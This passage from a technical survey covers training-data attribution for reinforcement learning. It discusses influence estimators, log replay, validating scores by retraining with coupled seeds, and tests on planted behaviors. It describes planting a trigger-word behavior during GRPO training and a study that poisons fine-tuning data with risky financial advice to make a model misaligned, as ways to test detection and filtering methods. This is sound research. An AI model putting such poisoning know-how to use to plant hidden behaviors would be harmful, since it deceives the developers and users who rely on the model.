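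Gottesman and colleagues' main estimator calculates the value of an action in a state by averaging the targets of similar recorded transitions. If $N$ targets average $\hat q$, removing a target $y$ changes the average by $(\hat q-y)/(N-1)$. With four targets of −0.2 and one of −0.7, the average is −0.3, and removing the outlier raises it by 0.1. This change then affects the estimates for earlier states that lead to this one. They derive an exact formula for the total effect, so they don't have to refit the estimator for each removal.

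In a test of the method on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, six of 6,863 transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%, and one of them changed it by 29%. In that transition, a patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply without any treatment. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. Another of the six seemed to have a wrong timestamp. After corrections to the data, neither transition had a large influence.

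Gottesman and colleagues also found that removing any one transition from a chain leading to a high reward often had the same effect as removing the whole chain. Adding up the transitions' individual effects would therefore count the same reward several times. On simulated cancer data, three estimators disagreed about which trajectories were most influential, so an influence score depends on the estimator as well as the data.

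Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain an agent's actions instead of an estimate of its value. They train an agent on a fixed dataset and proceed as follows:

1. A sequence model turns each trajectory, or piece of one, into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors.
3. They retrain the agent once without each cluster.
4. For a given state, they find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
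5. If several tie, they choose the cluster whose removal changes a summary vector of the dataset the least.

In a small grid-world with ten clusters, two clusters accounted for 87.5% of the attributions. Some decisions were attributed to trajectories that never passed near the state where the decision was made, so a search for similar states would have missed them.

The results for Seaquest, a submarine video game, are harder to interpret. The retrained agent chose a different action from the original agent about 90% to 94% of the time, whichever of the eight clusters was removed. Retraining on the full dataset with a new seed would show how much of this is noise. If all different actions count as equally distant, nearly every cluster ties and the fifth step determines the attribution. The attributions fit this explanation, since the two clusters whose removal changed the summary vector least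 received 31% and 26% of them. Removing another cluster cut the estimated value of the starting state from 86 to 3, but that cluster received only 3% of the attributions.

### Replaying a driving agent's log exactly

An agent that uses a table instead of a neural network makes exact replay possible. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan and colleagues trained an agent in the driving simulator CARLA. Its table has one value for each pair of a coarse driving state and one of nine actions, and learning changes one entry at a time:

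$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The log stores every update in order, with its step size $\alpha$, so replaying it reproduces the trained table exactly. Irfan and colleagues call an update a bad experience if it involved a safety event, such as leaving the road (a penalty of 100) or touching the lane edge (a penalty of 1). They compared the full agent with two replays, one that skipped the bad experiences and one that kept them but removed their penalties.

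Training had six stages of increasing difficulty, and each replay altered only one stage's log (for the full task, only the last 1,200 episodes). The table shows from how many of 40 test starts the policy reached the goal.

| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | Full agent | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
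| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still earns reward for progress, so the agent can learn to prefer it.

The drop from 33 to zero on the full task is large, but each replay altered more than a fifth of the updates, and many of the agent's choices were close, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions. Skipping the same number of ordinary updates might also have harmed the driving, but Irfan and colleagues did not run that control.

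They also explained individual decisions. They took 47 decisions that the altered agents made shortly before failing and that the full agent would have made differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the full agent's choice. In 46 cases, removing the group or its penalties made the full agent switch to the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience.

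In one case, the full agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. In training episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. The full agent preferred braking by 6.14, but without that experience it preferred driving straight on by 1.49. When only the penalty was removed, the agent still preferred braking, but by only 0.48, so most of the experience's effect came from the penalty.

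A single experience can matter this much because the table stores each state's values separately and its step sizes shrink slowly. The tenth update to an entry still moves it a quarter of the way to the new target. Hiraoka and colleagues needed groups of 5,000 experiences to see an effect on neural networks, so the median of one experience probably won't apply to language models.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed the decision, but this is an easy test for a table. A harder test, removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same state, changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed. In nine driving tests, the full agent took over from a failing agent at the explained decision. It reached the goal in three of the tests, and in none without the explaining experiences.

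### What carries over to PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO discard each episode after a few updates, but developers could keep a log of the episodes, minibatch order and random seeds. Replaying a log skips generating responses, which took about 90% of each training step in the CROPI experiments, so one replay might take about a tenth of the original training time. That would be practical for a few groups of suspicious episodes, but not for every episode.

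A developer could also use turn-over dropout in on-policy training by dividing a language model's trainable parameters into blocks and letting each batch of episodes update only half of them. However, PPO's probability ratio starts at 1 only if the policy being updated also generated the episode. The model would therefore have to generate each episode with the same mask it uses to train on that episode, and all the responses in a GRPO group would need the same mask. Off-policy training doesn't have this restriction, so an agent can act with the whole network and train only half of it.

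Findings about which experiences matter carry over less well from replay buffers to on-policy training. An early experience in a replay buffer keeps affecting the agent directly through thousands of samples, whereas PPO typically trains on each record about ten times, all within one round.

Recorded data also suit Q-learning better. Its update is valid whichever policy chose the action, while a policy-gradient update assumes fresh data.

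Even an exact replay doesn't account for how the altered agent would have explored. In CliffWalking, a small grid task that Irfan and colleagues also tested, stepping right from the start square leads off a cliff. The full agent gives this step a value of −109.17. Replaying training without the falls leaves the value at its initial 0.00, so the replayed agent keeps stepping off the cliff until time runs out. An agent that trained again without those falls would probably try the step, fall, and learn to avoid it. Its final policy would then differ little from the original, and in that case the replay overstates the influence of the original falls.

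Replay can also understate an episode's effect. Suppose a policy first learned a rare behavior from one lucky episode, then repeated it hundreds of times for reward. Removing that episode from the log leaves all the later successes, so a policy trained on the remaining log learns the behavior anyway. A policy that had to collect its own episodes without the lucky one might never have found the behavior.

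## Checking influence estimates against retraining

An influence score is a prediction of how a target function would change if some of the training data were removed. Researchers test these predictions by removing some of the data, retraining, and measuring how much the target function changed. They repeat this for many different removals and correlate the predicted changes with the observed ones. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two, and the Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. A high Spearman correlation means that the scores put the removals in roughly the right order, even if every predicted change is ten times too large.

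### Removing many records at once

The noise of resampled retraining usually hides the effect of a single record, so for their main test Liu and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced for supervised learning. It tests predictions about random subsets of the data. If $\tau(z)$ is the influence score of item $z$, and researchers remove subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ and retrain $R$ times without each one, the predicted and observed changes are

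$$\hat\Delta_m=\sum_{z\in S_m}\tau(z),\qquad \Delta_m=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R f(\theta_r^{-S_m})-f(\theta),$$

where $\theta_r^{-S_m}$ is the result of the $r$-th retraining without $S_m$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between $\hat\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_m$ across the $M$ subsets. The test takes $M\times R$ retrainings. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), for example, used 100 subsets with several random seeds for each.

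Removing more items at once makes their effect easier to distinguish from retraining noise. If the items' effects are independent and add up, the spread of the total effect across random subsets grows with the square root of the subset size. Removing 4,096 items at a time makes that spread 64 times as large as for single items, while the noise from retraining stays about the same. Achieving the same signal-to-noise ratio by averaging over single removals would take 4,096 times as many retrainings.

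The LDS is limited because it tests only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that very different joint effects can produce the same individual scores. Suppose a policy learns a behavior only if it trains on at least one episode of type A and one of type B, and the data contain two of each. If a developer keeps two of the four episodes, there are six possible pairs, four of which teach the behavior. By symmetry, all four episodes have the same score, so the sums are equal for all six pairs and don't show which pairs teach the behavior.

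### How well RL-IF predicts retraining

Liu and colleagues ran the LDS test on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They trained with KL-regularized PPO for two consecutive rounds. They then removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each subset, letting the altered policy collect new episodes. They measured the outcome with a validation loss based on their proxy for return. On FrozenLake, they removed single records, again collecting new episodes over two rounds, and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs.

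The table compares TracIn with RL-IF, the unrolled estimate, with and without the sampling term. The ± figures for FrozenLake are standard errors across seeds, and those for the robots appear to be standard errors across three seeds.

| Test | TracIn | RL-IF, optimization only | RL-IF, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, subsets (Spearman) | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah, subsets (Spearman) | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
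| FrozenLake, single records (Pearson) | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

Random scores had correlations of −0.031 on Ant and −0.063 on HalfCheetah, so RL-IF clearly has some predictive power, but its correlations on the robots are weak. Suppose a developer picks two of the subsets and uses RL-IF's scores to guess which removal raised the loss more. If predictions and outcomes are roughly Gaussian, the guess would be right about 56% of the time on Ant and 57% on HalfCheetah, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

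RL-IF's lead over TracIn is also uncertain. It is 1.3 combined standard errors on Ant and 1.7 on HalfCheetah, although a seed-by-seed comparison on the same subsets might be more precise. On FrozenLake, the full version leads TracIn by 0.9 standard errors and leads the optimization-only version, which scores below TracIn, by 1.4. FrozenLake is an easy case because its buffers contain many near-copies.

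The sampling term made no difference on the robots, but this is only weak evidence that the sampling effect is small. PPO's ratio may already include part of the effect, and over two rounds, a removal can change only one later buffer. Also, if two estimators both correlate with the truth at about 0.2, their agreement mostly reflects shared errors. A more direct test would be to retrain twice without each subset, once on the recorded second buffer and once on a new one, and compare the results.

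The size of the removals is also unclear. If the test used the settings Liu and colleagues list for their other robot runs, each buffer held only 4,096 records, so removing that many different records from the first round would leave nothing to train on. The removed samples were probably single uses of a record in a minibatch, which is the unit RL-IF scores. With 20 passes over the buffer, each round has about 82,000 such uses, so each removal would then have taken out only 5% of one round's training.

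Liu and colleagues also tested single removals with fixed-log replay, following each removal for one to five rounds. They present the results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and describe RL-IF's correlation with retraining as high and slowly declining over more rounds. TracIn's correlation was high for one round, but the method failed to capture effects over longer horizons. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* also reports a "strong correlation" under fixed-log replay.

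These results are encouraging for the first-order calculation itself, but Rege notes that replay tests hold later episodes fixed. The drop from "high" to about 0.2 could come from the new episodes, from adding up thousands of scores, or from noise in the retraining, and the published tests don't separate these causes.

No one has run these tests on a language model. Liu and colleagues applied RL-IF to a language model only to filter data, and they replaced the Hessian with a cruder approximation when they did, so the robot results are a poor guide to the accuracy of the language model's influence scores.

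The tests are so short partly because retraining takes time. At the running times Liu and colleagues report for Ant, the 9,600 two-round retrainings for three seeds would take about four days if run one after another. The same test over a full run of 500 rounds would take almost three years.

### Weak scores or noisy retraining

A low LDS can mean that the scores are poor or that the retraining results are noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to separate the two. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the outcome across retrainings on the same data, divided by the variance of the true average outcome across subsets. For the Pearson version of the LDS,

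$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without retraining noise and $\rho_R$ the correlation after averaging $R$ retrainings per subset. Using more subsets doesn't remove this bias.

In supervised tests, Vary and colleagues measured a $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. At 3.43, even perfect influence scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset, but 0.95 with the 32 that Liu and colleagues used. Noise of that size would therefore explain almost none of the weak result on Ant. $\lambda$ would have to be around 300 for noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.19. Reinforcement learning could conceivably be that noisy when each removal is small, but Liu and colleagues don't report $\lambda$, though they could estimate it from their 32 retrainings per subset.

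Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the differences between retrainings on the same subset and then correct for it. Two retrainings per subset are enough, which leaves computation for more subsets. Suppose a researcher has enough computation for 3,200 retrainings, the true correlation is weak, and $\lambda$ is 3.43. With 100 subsets and 32 retrainings each, the corrected correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. With 1,600 subsets and two retrainings each, the standard error is about 0.04, ignoring the error in the noise estimate. A separate correction for the small-sample bias of the Spearman correlation let them match the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32. They tested these corrections only on supervised models, but the noise formula doesn't depend on where the data came from.

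### How many runs a single effect needs

A developer who suspects one particular episode can't average over random subsets. They need to compare runs with and without that episode, and the number of runs depends on how the effect compares with the spread between runs. Let $d$ be the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the required number of pairs is about

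$$n=\frac{2(1-c)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

With independent runs, $c=0$, and detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes $2\times7.85/0.0025$, or about 6,300 pairs. If the outcomes in each pair are correlated with $c=0.9$, most of the chance variation cancels when we subtract one from the other, and about 630 pairs are enough.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs of runs for an effect of 0.05 |
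|---|---|
| 0 | 6,300 |
| 0.5 | 3,100 |
| 0.68 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 630 |
| 0.99 | 63 |

One way to get that correlation is to couple the seeds, so that both runs use the same random numbers. Sharma (2025, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*) measured it in an economic simulator that trains a government's tax policy, comparing training with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations for two economic outcomes under three training objectives ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one objective, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis detected the change.

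Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes training settled into, and that adding the basic income caused only small adjustments within that regime. An on-policy run might behave the same way if removing an episode rarely changes the kind of policy that emerges. If removal sometimes does change it, the correlation between paired runs will be lower. A negative correlation would make pairing less efficient than using independent runs.

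Even with coupling, checking every episode is impractical. The same unaltered runs can serve as the baseline for every comparison, but testing 100 episodes at a correlation of 0.9 would still take about 63,000 altered runs. Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect, and 16 independent pairs are enough if removing a whole group of episodes changes the outcome by one standard deviation.

Coupling could also improve an LDS test. If every subset were retrained with the same 32 seeds, any random variation that shifted all the outcomes equally would not affect the correlation. Liu and colleagues used independent runs, so their results don't show how strongly the outcomes of coupled PPO runs would correlate.

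### Sharing the luck of the environment

Setting the same seed in both runs is often not enough to give them the same random events. Many environments draw their random numbers from a single stream. If the altered policy takes one extra action, it uses up a number, and every later event gets a different draw than it did in the original run.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this problem by tying each draw to an event. In its simulated back office, a language model handles orders and refunds with software tools. The draw depends on the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times that event has already occurred, but not on the wording of the request. So the second attempt to read a particular order gets the same draw in both runs, whatever the model did in between.

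Sakib shares random draws among the responses in a GRPO group, which changes the training itself and can make the gradient noisier. In a two-action example with eight responses and a grader that wrongly fails 10% of successes, sharing the grader's draws reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but made the gradient's variance 2.2 times as large. Sharing draws between an original run and its altered copy is safer because each run still trains as usual and only the comparison between them changes.

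### Sharing the luck of the tokens

The policy's own choices need coupling too. With two actions, one uniform random number couples them well, as in the two-round example. With many actions, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per action and choose the action whose interval contains the random number, but how well this couples the choices depends on the order of the intervals.

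Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which the probabilities of four outcomes change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the original draw gave outcome 2. If the outcomes' intervals are in numerical order, the same draw now gives outcome 3, although outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 is as likely as before. If we swap the last two intervals, the draw gives outcome 4 instead.

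Their alternative is Gumbel-max sampling. The program draws a separate random number $g_v$ for each token $v$ from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution and chooses

$$\arg\max_v\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)+g_v\big].$$

This picks each token with exactly its probability under the policy. If the program reuses the same $g_v$ with a changed policy, the choice switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the one originally chosen. Suppose ten tokens each have probability 0.1, and an update moves 0.01 from the first token to the last. With a shared uniform draw, all nine boundaries between the tokens' intervals shift by 0.01, so the chosen token changes 9% of the time. With shared Gumbel noise, it changes about 1.8% of the time.

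Both samplers give every token the right probability, so the average effect of removing an episode is the same with either one. But for a particular run, coupled reruns with the two samplers can give different answers about what would have happened with the same random draws, and no data can show which answer is right. A researcher who reports a coupled effect for a single run should therefore name the sampler.

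Several studies have applied Gumbel-max sampling to language models, though not yet to data attribution in reinforcement learning. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) stored the state of the random number generator at each token, changed one token in a response, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new text was closer to the original than text generated with fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites student essays the same way, changing the model's input and replaying the recorded noise.

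Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, shared noise between different models, which is closer to comparing an original policy with an altered one. For very similar models, such as compressed versions of the same model, this reduced the number of samples needed to compare their accuracy by up to 75%. For two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the reduction was about 40% on one set of questions. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing noise gave no benefit. A 75% reduction, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, would cut the 6,300 pairs to about 1,600. But a training run has far more opportunities to diverge than these tests, which compared finished models on individual questions, many of them answered with a single letter.

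### Why coupled runs drift apart

Once the two runs produce different tokens at the same position, the policy conditions on different text from then on. The runs still share the same noise, but it now acts on different probabilities. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a story, the next sentence and a half stayed the same. The stories then diverged, with Maeve reunited with a lost love and Lyra losing everything.

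If each token has a 0.1% chance of differing between the two runs, a 1,000-token response has a 37% chance of being identical in both, and a 5,000-token response has less than a 1% chance. Removing one episode should change the policy much less than that at first. But even at 0.001% per token, about five responses would diverge in a round of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each. If any of those five gets a different reward, the next update also differs, and the policies move further apart before they collect the next buffer. After hundreds of rounds, the runs may share little more than their starting point and the order of the prompts.

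If the program uses a single random stream, a shorter response also changes the random numbers used for the tokens of later responses. The remedy, similar to Sakib's, is to make each draw depend on the round, the prompt, the response's place in the group and the token's position.

### Rounding errors

Two runs can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the removed episode. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256 because 257 rounds down to 256, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this effect as a source of irreproducible results when graphics processors split up long sums.

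Shared seeds don't prevent these differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may batch the same request with different requests each time, and that the batch size can affect how the software adds numbers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests without random sampling in which accuracy on a math benchmark varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Reasoning models' answers to almost every problem diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

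In a leave-one-out test, deleting an episode can change floating-point rounding simply by making the batch smaller. Keeping the episode in the batch and multiplying its loss by zero avoids this, provided the batch's total loss is still divided by the same number. Researchers should also rerun the original training with nothing removed, because any difference between those runs is noise.

In a simulator, that difference can be almost zero. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to hover with PPO. The learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided over 500,000 steps, while those of five runs with different seeds varied widely. Reproducibility is harder for large language models. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) fixed every seed in its GRPO runs but warned that exact repetition might still be impossible. It estimated that strictly deterministic software would make training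 three to five times slower.

If determinism slows runs threefold, it saves computation compared with independent runs only when it raises the correlation above 0.67. If it slows them fivefold, the correlation must be above 0.8. At 0.9, the 630 pairs would take as much computation as 1,900 to 3,150 ordinary pairs, which is still less than 6,300. The slowdown may also shrink. Software that gives the same result whatever the batch size slows matrix multiplication by only about 20%, though its results still depend on the type of processor. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents Unimatch, a system for bitwise-consistent reinforcement learning of language models.

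Removing episodes causes drift even when training is deterministic, so a developer should measure the correlation before running a large experiment. A pilot with 20 coupled pairs would estimate a true correlation of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.04.

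## Testing attribution on a planted behavior

Testing influence scores by retraining takes many runs. A test that takes less compute is to plant a behavior, so that its cause is known in advance, and check whether attribution methods find it. In October 2026, Nautiyal did this for GRPO with an open test harness called BehaviorTrace. He tested existing scores rather than proposing a new one, and found that most of their apparent success had simpler explanations.

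### Planting a nonsense word

Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 200 steps on ten examples that paired the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the response "QZXBT". This warm-up made QZXBT common enough for GRPO to reinforce. He then trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, adding a bonus to the reward of some early rollouts that contained QZXBT. He repeated the procedure with three seeds.

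The evidence that the boosted rollouts caused the behavior comes from the retraining test described in the background section, which Nautiyal ran in an earlier, closely matched setup. The drops of 35, 15 and 30 percentage points amount to seven, three and six of the 20 test prompts, so the smallest would not be convincing alone. Together with the random removals, which changed nothing, they are good evidence that the boosted rollouts strengthened the behavior as a group, but the test doesn't measure what any single rollout contributed.

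Nautiyal compared three gradient scores: TracInCP, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), and a score modeled on TRAK. GAS is TracInCP with cosines in place of dot products. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) introduced it in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* and ran a similar test on a fixed dataset. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. These networks classified every new zero as an airplane, whereas networks trained without the planted zeros classified new zeros almost at random.

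None of the standard scores consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential images for a new zero. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the zeros' losses, and therefore their gradients, were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. After Hammoudeh and Lowd divided out gradient length, the top five were consistently zeros. In GRPO, by contrast, gradient length can make a score look better than it is.

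### Gradient size can reveal the bonus

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of a GRPO update exactly. If $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are right and rewards are 0 or 1, the group's update, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single right answer. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong and so produce no update.

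Suppose all eight responses earn the same reward, and a researcher adds a bonus to one of them. That response's advantage rises from zero to 2.65, and the others fall to −0.38. The size of the bonus doesn't affect these numbers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows in proportion to the bonus. A bonus of 0.01 therefore produces the same update as a bonus of 1, as long as 0.01 is much larger than the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the smaller bonus would produce an update a hundredth of the size.

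So a large gradient can indicate that a bonus broke a tie, even without information about which behavior earned the bonus. Nautiyal tested this by ranking training steps by gradient size alone. The ranking found the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. On two of the three seeds, it matched or beat the best score that used a target.

Nearly all of this success came from separating the part of the run in which training was changing the policy, which Nautiyal calls the trained window, from the rest. Within the window, every method was near chance. In his figures, the chance rate was 8% to 10% over the whole run but 43% to 47% inside the window. Picking steps at random from the window would therefore do 4.7 to 5.4 times as well as picking them at random from the whole run, and at least as well as ranking them by gradient size.

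Using cosines doesn't solve this problem, because GAS can still separate steps that trained the policy from steps that didn't, even though it ignores gradient length. A step with no gradient has no direction to compare with the target, and the direction of a tiny gradient may be mostly noise.

BehaviorTrace also includes a baseline built on the single-round framework of Hu and colleagues. It gives all the steps in the trained window the same score, so it performs exactly at chance within that window. This result is a weak test of their gradient scores, which they designed to compare records within one round.

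### Fluency can predict the label

Nautiyal next tested individual rollouts. The training logs contained only hashes of the responses, not their text, so he generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100 of each run and tested whether gradient scores could separate those with the planted behavior from those without it. GAS was the only score using a target that he tested on individual rollouts.

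By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses showed the behavior, which created another confound. If a policy writes a word 90% of the time, leaving it out lowers a response's log-probability by 2.2 compared with writing it. Responses without the word therefore tend to be less probable under the policy, and any score related to probability will partly predict the label. This includes gradient scores, because improbable tokens have larger gradients.

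Nautiyal measured fluency as the average log-probability per token. At all three checkpoints, fluency predicted the label at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same responses. The confound was weaker at the checkpoint where the behavior was least common, as this explanation implies.

To control for fluency, he fitted a straight line of each score against fluency within a group of responses and kept only what the line didn't explain. After this correction, GAS and gradient size each beat chance on two of the three seeds, and which did better varied by seed. On seed 2, for example, gradient size had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The correction may leave some of the confound in place, because a score's relationship with fluency may not be linear.

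Generating new responses from the same checkpoint was also enough to reverse a verdict. Nautiyal generated a second set of responses from two of the checkpoints, and GAS had AUCs of 0.446 and 0.526. The usual confidence intervals come from resampling one set of responses, so they don't reflect how much the result would change with newly generated responses or a new training run. With only two sets per checkpoint, Nautiyal couldn't separate these two sources of variation.

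Some instability also occurs on fixed datasets. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. Changing the order produces a different model, though, whereas Nautiyal's second sets of responses came from the same model as the first.

### The planted word's own gradient

The only positive result that held on all three seeds came from comparing the planted word's gradient with two targets. Nautiyal built one target from responses in which the behavior occurred and the other from constructed text. The cosine with the first target ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, and the cosine with the second was near zero or negative. All three seeds met the criterion he had set before the test, which required the lower confidence bound for the first target to be above 0.05 and the upper bound for the second to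 be below 0.05.

The gradient of the whole response did not align with the target, which fits the dilution described earlier.

The model's architecture may explain some of the alignment. Qwen2.5-1.5B stores one row of numbers, $E_v$, for each token $v$, and uses the same row to read the token and to write it. When it writes, the token's raw score is $E_v\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal state at that position. Through this output score, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its row is

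$$\nabla_{E_v}\log\pi(v)=(1-\pi(v))\,h.$$

Two appearances of the same word therefore change the same row, and in similar directions if the model's internal states are similar. Constructed text could put the model in a different state, which would explain why that target failed. But any word that recurs in similar contexts should show some alignment for the same reason, so a good control would be to measure the alignment for an ordinary word in the same responses.

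Even a perfect token score would only partly answer Nautiyal's question. It could show which part of a response contains the behavior, but at step 100 most responses contained the planted word, including many that had nothing to do with how the model learned it. Nautiyal describes the token-level result as a lead rather than a validated method.

### Six checks

Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist for testing attribution in reinforcement learning:

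1. Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size that uses no target.
2. Before choosing a threshold for success, work out the chance rate and the best possible score.
3. Confirm that the compressed gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behavior.
4. Build the target from responses in which the behavior actually occurs.
5. Compare the method with a fluency baseline, and control for fluency in the results.
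6. Repeat the test with several training seeds and several sets of generated responses.

The second check would have ruled out some tests in advance. Inside the trained window, the chance rate was 43% to 47%, so even a perfect ranking could do only 2.1 to 2.3 times as well as chance. A researcher who required three times chance would have rejected every method. The third check matters because compression often begins by leaving out part of the model. If a researcher computed gradients only for the attention layers, the scores would miss any change to the planted word's row.

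Most of these checks take little computation. Gradient lengths are easy to calculate once you have the gradients, and measuring fluency takes only a forward pass. The repeated training runs take a lot of computation, but they are unnecessary for a method that can't outperform gradient length or fluency on one run.

Nautiyal also checked that each run had started from scratch and produced the expected number of rollouts. These checks caught a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt, mixing the checkpoints and ground-truth files of two runs. Attribution on that run would have compared scores with the wrong ground truth, even though training appeared to have worked.

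### How much one small model can show

A rare word with a direct reward should be an easy target for attribution. Searching the rollouts for the word and combining the results with each rollout's advantage nearly recovers the ground truth, so a developer wouldn't need gradient scores to find this behavior. But if gradient scores can't reliably identify such an obvious cause, there is little reason to trust them on subtler ones without further evidence.

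The rollout test showed that GAS could not reliably detect the behavior in new responses after the behavior had become common. This is limited evidence against attribution, because the test didn't score the rollouts that trained the model. Scoring those rollouts at the steps that used them might work better. A fairer test would require saving the text of every rollout and scoring it before the behavior saturated.

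The warm-up also limits the conclusion. Supervised training taught the model to associate the two nonsense words before GRPO began, so the boosted rollouts strengthened an existing behavior. All three seeds used the same small model and algorithm. The link between gradient size and reward variance depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it may not hold in the same form for PPO.

### Similar tests on fixed data

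Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test in pretraining. They removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model without them to confirm that it failed to learn that construction or fact, and then checked whether influence scores recovered the removed sentences. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant but didn't always contain the construction or fact itself.

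Part of their method could help with the fluency problem. They computed each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, which largely cancels the influence on whatever the two test sentences share. For the planted word, a researcher could compute a rollout's influence on a response containing the word and subtract its influence on the same response without it.

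In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee planted a bad data source in supervised fine-tuning by mixing 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the risky advice makes a model broadly misaligned. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 documents to remove, including EK-FAC, which approximates the classical influence function, and an activation method and a probe, which both score documents by the model's internal activations.

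| How they chose the removed documents | Financial documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The gradient-based method found many of the bad documents, but removing them reduced misalignment barely more than removing random documents. The activation method found slightly fewer, but removing those reduced misalignment much more. The number of bad documents a method finds therefore imperfectly predicts how much of the behavior removing them will prevent.

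### When no particular example is to blame

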